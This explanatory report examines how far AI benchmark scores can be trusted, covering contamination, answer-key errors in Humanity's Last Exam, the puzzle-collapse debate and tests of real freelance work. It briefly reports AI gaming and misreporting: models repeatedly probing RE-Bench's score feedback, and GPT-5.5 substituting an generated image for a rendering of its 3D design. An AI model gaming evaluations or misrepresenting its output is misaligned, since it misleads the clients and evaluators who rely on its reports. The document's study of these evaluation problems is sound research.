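A model can also gain from practice without having seen any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been separately trained to follow instructions. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

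Around the time that newer models began to outscore older ones, some developers had started mixing questions and instructions into their training data, so the higher scores may not have meant that developers had learned to build better models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't inspect most of this data, so they gave all the models the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. When they tested the models again, the gap between newer and older models had shrunk to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

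The team then produced a similar gap on purpose by giving older models extra practice, which raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K.

A further experiment tested whether newer models had memorised answers or had practised the question format. Testers usually don't show models the answer options in ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI) or HellaSwag (a test of common sense). They instead check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the text. Newer and older models did about equally well when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. They should have led in both formats if they had memorised the answers, so their lead came from being better at multiple choice.

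The results still show progress, since models trained with more computing power scored higher even after the extra practice. But the apparent progress at a fixed amount of computing power mostly disappeared. Answering in a requested format is also a useful skill, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider the practice cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which the organisers of the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City never banned.

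Some developers openly train their models for benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes how to rank documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and train on the top tenth.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applies the idea to models trained specifically to reason. On published scores, versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that had received such training beat the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained every version on the benchmark's own questions. They supplied one correct answer, then rewarded each model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. After this training, the average gap nearly vanished, although one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its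 lead. The brief training might have taught some reasoning instead of only making the task familiar. The models were also small, so the result may not hold for the leading ones.

### Choosing which results to publish

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, and each would correctly answer 90% of questions like those in GPQA Diamond in the long run. Because the benchmark has 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the ten scores vary independently and the developer publishes only the best, the published score will average about 93%. This overstates the model's ability even though no questions leaked and the score is real.

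Models can make the same kind of choice during a test. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning assignments, let participants submit trial solutions and see their scores. According to Fodor, people had little time to exploit this in eight hours, but the models quickly tried many slightly different solutions. Developers can also choose among prompts, harnesses and benchmarks. It is hard to estimate how much this inflates published scores, because outsiders can't count the results that companies never release.

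### Shortcuts in the items and the grading

A model can sometimes score well without doing the intended work. Fodor describes a program that gave the same output to every instruction. Its designers formatted this output to mislead automatic graders, and it fooled even graders as advanced as GPT-4 about 80% of the time.

Shortcuts in the questions are harder to spot. Some older language models, asked whether one sentence followed from another, relied on words such as "all" and "some", and did badly on items where those words gave no clue. Language models have also beaten human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. Other researchers then trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters reversed, and these models did slightly better than models trained on normal text. The predictions were still correct, so a laboratory might find them useful,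 but the score is poor evidence that the models understood neuroscience as an expert does.

### What happens when testers alter the problems

Changing a problem without changing how to solve it can expose shortcuts and memorised answers. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (Apple, 2024), which turned GSM8K problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores differed between versions of the same problem, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them sharply. Fodor lists similar failures from that period. Slight rewording led ChatGPT to change between 20% and 40% of its answers to some kinds of question, and reordering multiple-choice options could change a model's accuracy by up to 25 points.

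Recent models are much more consistent. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the top models averaged about 86% when they had to succeed on every repeat and every closely related version of a prompt. Changing the prompts may explain little of the drop from their single-try scores, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would get all five right only 86% of the time.

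In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages whose rules conflict with the usual patterns of text, then asked models to write in them without seeing examples. A program that only reproduced familiar patterns should have failed. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five models or settings, including a small open model and GPT-4o, which was already old by then. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. These results count against the view that language models can only repeat surface patterns, although performance was uneven and Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that it amounts to human understanding.

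### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A model loses a point for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. This is especially likely on hard exams that, like Humanity's Last Exam, keep only questions that leading models fail. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys and models solve 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 of those. It also keeps all 50 faulty questions, unless a model makes the same mistake as the writer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21% before any reviewer sees the questions.

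*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several leading models made eight attempts each. The team's own experts then made the final decisions, confirming 668 questions unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the faulty questions, which produced 1,143 revised ones. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because nobody available could settle them.

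One faulty question was about a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the larger model would accept the draft if both models were identical. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, but the official answer was less than 100% because of tiny numerical differences between chip operations.

It would be wrong to conclude that 73% of the exam was faulty. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" doesn't mean wrong. The effect on scores gives a better idea of the damage:

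| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

GPT-5.2's score rose 38 points, from 14% to 52%, on the questions whose text or answer had changed, and 10 points overall, which implies that the auditors had corrected about a quarter of the text-only questions used in this comparison. The corrections did not change the models' ranking, because scores on the original exam had understated every model's ability by a similar amount.

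The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen gained no more than its rivals. A more serious concern is that the auditors used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have pulled some corrected answers towards what models tend to say. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a separate review of physics questions, in which 16 of the 99 examined closely had incorrect or physically impossible answers. Others had several defensible answers. For instance, a question about metal fatigue assumed a limit of ten million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice.

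### When the test hides what a model can do

Scores can also be too low because testers don't draw out an ability that the model has, a problem called poor elicitation. The changed settings that tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 are one example. Wang and Heckel found another in a benchmark of clinical decisions, where base models did poorly when tested directly. After the same brief training as before, they were about as accurate as human doctors. A hospital that wants to know how the model behaves without this training should still use the first score, but that score underestimates what the model could do with it.

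The best-known dispute about such failures began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

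The researchers gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that they read and produce, and a simulator checked every move. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size, around eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

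*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), largely drafted by Anthropic's Claude Opus, replied to the Apple paper within days. Its most damaging point was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple team had tested such cases and marked every answer wrong.

Lawsen also argued that models were running out of space, or acting as if they were. At about ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks takes 330,000 tokens. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials.

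In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. The models had failed at eight disks, which takes only 255 moves and fits easily within the limit. The first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves. Lawsen conceded that this was well below the limit but thought the models might be stopping early by choice, which can't explain an illegal move. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing a program that solves one is little evidence of reasoning. This is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, a standard programming exercise. But if a model can describe the method and fails only when it writes out hundreds of moves, it is more accurate to say that it can't carry out a long procedure reliably than that it can't reason.

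### Later tests of the collapse

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer couldn't be the obstacle, but the model still began to struggle at about eight disks. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. It also easily solved the puzzles with a two-person boat, including the size at which the models in Apple's study had collapsed. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, because those puzzles leave very few ways to succeed.

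Why would a model that handles five disks fail at eight? A fixed chance of error on every move doesn't explain it well. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier text build up as the task gets longer, until they tip it into a wrong output. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which errors can go. With two directions it reduces to

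accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two explanations for an invented model that solves the five-disk puzzle 95% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Fixed error rate per move | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

The last column looks like a collapse, although the model uses the same method throughout. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one. The formula plausibly explains failures on long, repetitive tasks, but these tests don't prove that it explains all of them.

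The formula also weakens a later argument about the collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sudden drops, often of more than 50%. They reason that performance should fall gradually if models truly reason step by step, and abruptly if they rely on familiar patterns. But an accumulation of small errors can also cause an abrupt drop, so we can't tell from the shape of the curve which explanation is right.

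How a model fails is more informative. *BeyondBench* (2025) records a small Qwen model's attempt at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The output contained 22 correct moves, an illegal one, 40 more lines of mostly meaningless moves, and a final statement that it had finished. The model had evidently lost track of the disks and didn't check.

Checking each step can keep errors from spoiling a long solution. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to a separate run of a model, discarded suspicious answers and took votes until one option was far enough ahead. It completed more than a million moves without a mistake. This shows that a system can execute a long solution reliably, but not that one model could have planned and carried out the whole solution alone.

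Stronger models have also overcome some of the original failures without such help. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro can solve block-stacking problems, and that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of shrinking. Models up to late 2025 still made mistakes when they had to write out very long procedures by themselves. This part of the Apple result has held up much better than the claim of a general limit on reasoning.

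### Safeguards and their limits

Keeping test items private stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar questions. A developer who submits many models to the same hidden test can also gradually learn about its items from the scores. Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Zhai and colleagues could audit Humanity's Last Exam only because its questions were public.

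Fresh items reduce the risk of leaks without this secrecy. *JFinBench* (2026), for example, draws on the latest Japanese financial certification exams. But each new edition can introduce errors. Reviewers of early versions found that the software had mistaken statements within a question for answer options and had copied notes such as "continued on the next page" into the text. New editions may also be easier or harder than old ones, which makes scores hard to compare across years. Designers can try to keep a test hard by collecting new questions that current models get wrong, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress under this method can stall after a few rounds.

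Giving every model the same training before a test addresses unequal practice, which private and fresh items do not. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend this as standard procedure because benchmarks of similar skills otherwise rank models inconsistently. Testers can do this only with models they can train, which rules out many commercial ones. Scores also depend on the choice of practice material, which changed one model's mathematics score by more than 16 points in Wang and Heckel's experiments.

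Audits can start small. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among 73 questions. This method misses any wrong key that matches a mistake most models make, because those answers are marked correct. Some errors may be tolerable when ranking models. The Max Planck researchers proved that noisy answer labels need not prevent reliable rankings, which is consistent with the unchanged order of models on the corrected Humanity's Last Exam. Errors do matter for a claim that a model has passed a human baseline, because that claim depends on the score itself.

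Reporting uncertainty helps readers ignore differences that could be due to chance. Testers who only want to know which of two models is better can keep adding questions until the evidence is strong enough, an approach that *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) develops. But error bars only account for chance in which questions were selected, not for errors in the answer key. A score of 33% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about one point, while correcting the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam raised GPT-5.2's score by ten points.

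## Do gains on reasoning tests carry over to other tasks and to real work?

Fresh questions and a correct answer key make a score more trustworthy, but they don't show how far the ability behind it extends. One question is whether training a model on hard mathematics problems also makes it better at planning, law or conversation. Another is whether models with higher scores do better at paid work. The answers can differ, since scores in two subjects may rise together only because developers buy training data for both.

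### How models learn from checkable problems

Developers improve reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which is training that rewards a model when a program or an answer key confirms its output. Take the puzzle with four lamps, whose answer is three presses. The model writes, say, eight solutions. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The training then makes the steps in better-than-average solutions more likely and the steps in worse-than-average ones less likely. In a common version of the method, called GRPO, each solution's weight in this update is

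weight = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, or all are wrong, no solution differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

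Problems with automatically checkable answers are easiest to find in mathematics and programming. Many mathematics problems have a single number as the answer, and a set of tests can check a short program in seconds. A legal strategy or a kitchen design has no answer key. People can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A second language model grades faster, but the model in training may learn to get higher grades from it without doing better work.

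Even in mathematics and programming, the reward depends only on what the checker measures. A model gets the full reward for reaching the correct answer by a bad argument, or for writing a program that passes its tests but that other programmers could not maintain.

### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models that did well on mathematics benchmarks, and found that only some had also improved on other tasks. These included reasoning tasks, such as science questions, coding and planning, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The paper's transferability index divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. If training raised a model's mathematics score by 40% and its other scores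 by 10%, the index would be 25%. It would be negative if the other scores fell.

These models came from developers who used different data and methods, so the comparison alone couldn't explain the difference. Huan and colleagues therefore trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received rewards for correct answers. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other domains, while supervised fine-tuning often made it lose abilities it had started with. Supervised fine-tuning also changed the model's internal representations and word choice much more than reinforcement learning did. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning only strengthens things the model already sometimes writes.

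So mathematics training can help elsewhere, at least in a model of this size, but the same problems can help or harm depending on the training method. Transfer also depends on the subject. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on checkable problems from six domains. Training on other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, coding and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model trained on them directly. Transfer seems to work best where a model already has a lot of relevant knowledge.

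Some of the apparent transfer between tasks may come from a habit of answering at length and in the right format, rather than from better reasoning. When Wang and Heckel briefly trained models on a benchmark's own questions, most of the advantage of the reasoning-trained versions over the original disappeared.

Outsiders cannot run such experiments on the leading commercial models. The timing of progress is consistent with reasoning gains carrying over to many other tasks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But developers were also collecting training data for many more subjects during those years, which could have produced the same acceleration.

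### Results in places where models had less practice

In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually rely on specialised models for this. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*.

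A laboratory test is harder to game than an exam, because a plausible answer doesn't make a protein bind. But specialised models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result comes from the models working together. How impressive 11% is also depends on how often specialised tools succeed with the same targets. And biology is well represented in scientific text, so the model was applying a great deal of existing knowledge in a new way. Cheng and colleagues' results would lead us to expect transfer in such cases.

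Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program played random games, stopped them midway and kept positions with a single best move, which the model has to find. Epoch keeps the variant secret and doesn't publish the positions or the instructions, to make it unlikely that models have practised the game. Models have improved at these puzzles, but they may well have read about the original game, and puzzles from other games could be good preparation.

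In Epoch AI's programming test, *MirrorCode*, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. It can read the documentation, run the original any number of times and compare outputs. Its version must then produce identical output on every test, including hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions failed one test out of 2,001. Epoch thinks the job would take an engineer working without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

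For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has models write each program twice, generally once in the popular language Go and once in Ada, which far fewer people use. Models do nearly as well in rare languages, which suggests that they have learned how to structure a large program and not just common phrases in common languages. This is weaker evidence that they can do well without practice in a language, because developers can train models in rare languages too. A checker that looks only at a program's output works for any language, and researchers have already trained small models this way in Fortran and OCaml.

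The original programs' code was probably also in the models' training data. Memorisation can't fully explain the results, because the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

### Can a model get better at a game by playing it?

Besides transferring what they already know, people cope with unfamiliar tasks by learning on the job. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models can do this too. The benchmark uses Earthborne Rangers, a wilderness adventure game played mostly with cards. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. The benchmark covers five in-game days, which take an experienced player two to four hours, and players can achieve up to 21 objectives.

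In Epoch AI's original study, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played a board game 10 or 30 times, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed flat, far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones because they started higher.

The researchers traced much of the failure to "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. When the deck is empty, the day ends. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, which allows about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 points per round, which allows about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points, which allowed fewer than eight, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles around them. They also tried few different decks, although the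 best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Giving the models an expert's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

That was in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts, largely by exploiting one card that lets a player avoid most of the game's difficulties with fatigue and travel. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that the best human player had used the same trick. Epoch has since banned the card because it wanted to measure the whole range of skills the game requires. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but working out how to exploit an overpowered card is also a form of learning, and no earlier model had managed it. On average, leading models now score above the median human tester, and they occasionally match the best.

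A model could still get a high score by playing well from the start. To isolate learning, Epoch AI compares a model's result after ten games with its result when it gets only two and must score immediately. In July the difference was around zero or negative, which suggested that models don't improve with practice. By October, however, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

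Some of the early failure may have come from the setup. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher when the harness summarised its record of earlier games sooner. An outside audit argued that the arrangements for notes and summaries held models back. Epoch kept most of them because it wants to know how well a model organises its own notes. This kind of learning is also limited because the model itself doesn't change, so it loses what it has learned if nobody passes the notes on.

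The human comparison is rough as well, since it rests on 13 people from the designers' networks. But models have improved at another game too. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported that leading models, which months earlier could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire, now won over 90% of games at its easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

### Judging which ideas are good

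Research ideas are poorly suited to reinforcement learning because, unlike a game with a clear winner, they can take years to prove good or bad. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better of two AI-safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

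With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is about five points, so the best model was only about two standard errors above chance. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models; two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A sample this small can't establish that judgement got worse, but there is no sign that it improved along with scores in mathematics and science. A model that disagrees with the experts might be right, but finding out would require carrying out the proposed research.

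AI agents have shown the same weakness in longer trials. R&D World describes agents that had $3,000 and six days to do research on their own. They were capable at reviewing the literature, writing code and running experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" scores.

Hugging Face's *Can LLMs play the game of science* found a related problem in early 2026 when it tested 12 models on a card game in which players try to discover a hidden rule. At each turn, a model proposes a card, learns whether it fits, and decides whether to announce its guess at the rule. How cautious or bold a model was mattered almost as much as its ability to find the rule, and every model was overconfident. Benchmarks with one answer per question rarely expose this problem, because a model loses nothing by guessing early.

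### Do higher scores mean better work?

Giving models actual jobs is the obvious way to check whether reasoning scores predict usefulness to an employer, which is a question of criterion validity. For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up a floor plan. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of human work and $200.

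OpenAI's GDPval, which takes its name from gross domestic product, covers a much wider range of occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two tests:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 past freelance projects | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations |
| Usual output | 3D models, designs, video, audio | Documents and spreadsheets |
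| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | Experts compare AI and human work |
| Best result, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

The GDPval figure counts ties as well as wins. So in the same month, leading models matched or beat professionals on about three-quarters of the GDPval jobs but almost none of the other set. When GDPval launched in 2025, the leading model scored about 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*.

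RLI scores then rose quickly. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 38 of 240 projects (15.8%), compared with 6 for the best system less than eight months earlier. Part of this increase comes from better testing. According to Brand and Burnham, the first tests gave models an hour and little of the software they needed. By July, models had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work until they improved it. But in broadly the same setup, Fable 5 completed 38 projects while Opus 4.8 completed 20, although the testers gave Fable a budget three times as large because its prices were higher.

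GPT-5.5 completed only 15 of the projects, or 6.3%. That would have been hard to predict from its science score alone, which is about 93% on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning scores are more useful for ranking models, since newer models with higher scores have generally completed more projects, but they aren't dependable for that either. Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the original Humanity's Last Exam, but it completed 3 projects and Opus completed 10. The counts are small, though, and the two models ran in different software.

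A model can also make a leap in reasoning while its score on a work test drops. GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in tests run by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than its predecessor on economically weighted tasks and about 80 points higher on long office projects. Under the usual formula for Elo, a rating system from chess, an 80-point lead means winning about 61% of direct comparisons, so both changes are modest. On the office projects, Artificial Analysis found that Astra's analysis had improved but its presentation had got worse.

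### What happened when programmers used AI

Benchmarks test what AI does alone, whereas most people use it as an assistant. In 2025 the evaluator METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

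The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, and these programmers knew their projects so well that an assistant could give them little new information. The lasting lesson is that people misjudge how much AI helps them, here by about 40 percentage points, so user surveys are weak evidence about productivity.

METR started a second trial later that year and published results in February 2026. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% among programmers who returned from the original study, with a plausible range from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks for which they most wanted it out of the trial. Randomised trials of AI in programming need participants who will accept working either with or without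 it, and such people are becoming hard to find.

METR also reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. Besides passing tests, maintainers want code that is readable, fits the rest of the project and leaves other features intact.

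### AI agents in charge of a business

Running a business requires many kinds of judgement over several weeks. In Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers and took unusual orders, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and lost money. In a second phase, newer models with better tools for tracking customers and costs mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still talk them into bad decisions.

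A shop whose customers enjoy tricking the manager isn't typical, but exams don't test whether a model can resist an unreasonable customer. Andon Café goes further. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes it as a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. He expects more tests like this, probably as a series of case studies. Such tests are realistic, but their results are hard to compare because no two businesses have the same customers and one lucky contract can change the result.

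### Why do exam scores overstate ability at work?

Task length alone doesn't explain the gap across different kinds of work. Mistakes accumulate over long tasks, and in programming, longer tasks are harder for AI. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less successful on tasks that take professionals longer. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. And in MirrorCode, one model worked for 19 days without help.

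Unclear goals probably matter more. MirrorCode and the freelance projects are both long, but a model in MirrorCode can compare its output with the original at any time and check exactly how much is left to do. A client who wants an advertisement that "builds trust" gives no such test. Windfall Trust thinks this helps to explain why models do so much better on GDPval, which has more detailed instructions, than on the RLI. Brand and Burnham say that the RLI also gives models all the information they need. Both can be true, because a brief may include every file and still leave the freelancer to decide what good animation looks like.

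When output is hard to grade, developers can't easily reward good work in training, and a model can't easily tell when its own work is bad. In one RLI project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It delivered a 3D model without textures and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering the 3D model. A human judge who opened the 3D file could see the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. The automatic judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers choose between versions, but a model trained on its judgments might learn to make bad work look better.

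The benchmarks provide less evidence about how models handle missing context, because they mostly remove that problem. An employee has to know which colleague to ask, what the company promised last year, and which of four spreadsheets is current. GDPval supplies the necessary files, and neither it nor the RLI allows follow-up questions to the client. APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, hides the relevant documents among irrelevant ones, and the best score on it in February was 30%. Its designers also chose tasks that were hard for models, so the irrelevant documents aren't the only reason for the low score. Brand and Burnham conclude that even perfect results on all three tests would show that AI can take over many separate tasks, but not whole jobs.

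### Is the gap closing, or is adoption slow?

Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, says on its podcast that in 2020 he would have expected much larger economic effects from a model that could score even 50% on GPQA. He suspects that real, long-running work is inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark. Burnham replies that people expected too much from such tests, and that enormous investment and growing revenue are signs of a large impact.

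An optimist can also point to the speed of change. Within months, the best RLI score rose more than sixfold and models began to learn from replaying a board game. On this view, the gap between exams and work exists mostly because abilities that are hard to train arrive a year or two after the easy ones. The evidence for work with pictures, sound and design supports this view, but TASTE so far does not.

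Another reply is that AI can already do much more than people have organised themselves to use. People have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet, and it reached close to 53% of the population within three years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But in Epoch AI's polling, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. They may not have learned to delegate more, or they may have tried and found the results unusable.

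Slow adoption could explain weak productivity statistics, but not why Fable 5 failed 84% of the freelance projects. Judges assessed the work itself, such as a floor plan, so the result didn't depend on companies reorganising to use AI.

Steady progress could nevertheless have little economic effect for a long time and then a large one. Suppose a client can hire a professional for $200, or first spend $50 on an AI attempt and $30 on checking it, and hire the professional only if the attempt fails. Trying the AI first saves money on average only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. At 16%, the client loses money. If each attempt costs $150, the limit the testers set for Fable 5, the AI has to succeed more than 90% of the time. Cheaper models and easier checking could therefore matter as much as higher scores.

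OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, reports that clients' demand is shifting between kinds of work. It also reports that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours, so at least some clients are paying people to do more with AI.

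## Can a test show that AI surpasses every human?

Specialist exams and freelance projects compare AI with capable professionals. Superintelligence means surpassing the best people alive, and most tests can't show that because people wrote the answers and the human baseline comes from whoever happened to take the test.

### Where human answer keys run out

The writer of an exam question usually knows the answer. A model that gets every question right is therefore at least as good as the writers on those questions, but it scores 100% whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Mistakes in the answer key can also rank a worse solver above a better one. If 5 of 100 official answers are wrong, a flawless solver scores 95, while one that makes the same 5 mistakes as the writers scores 100.

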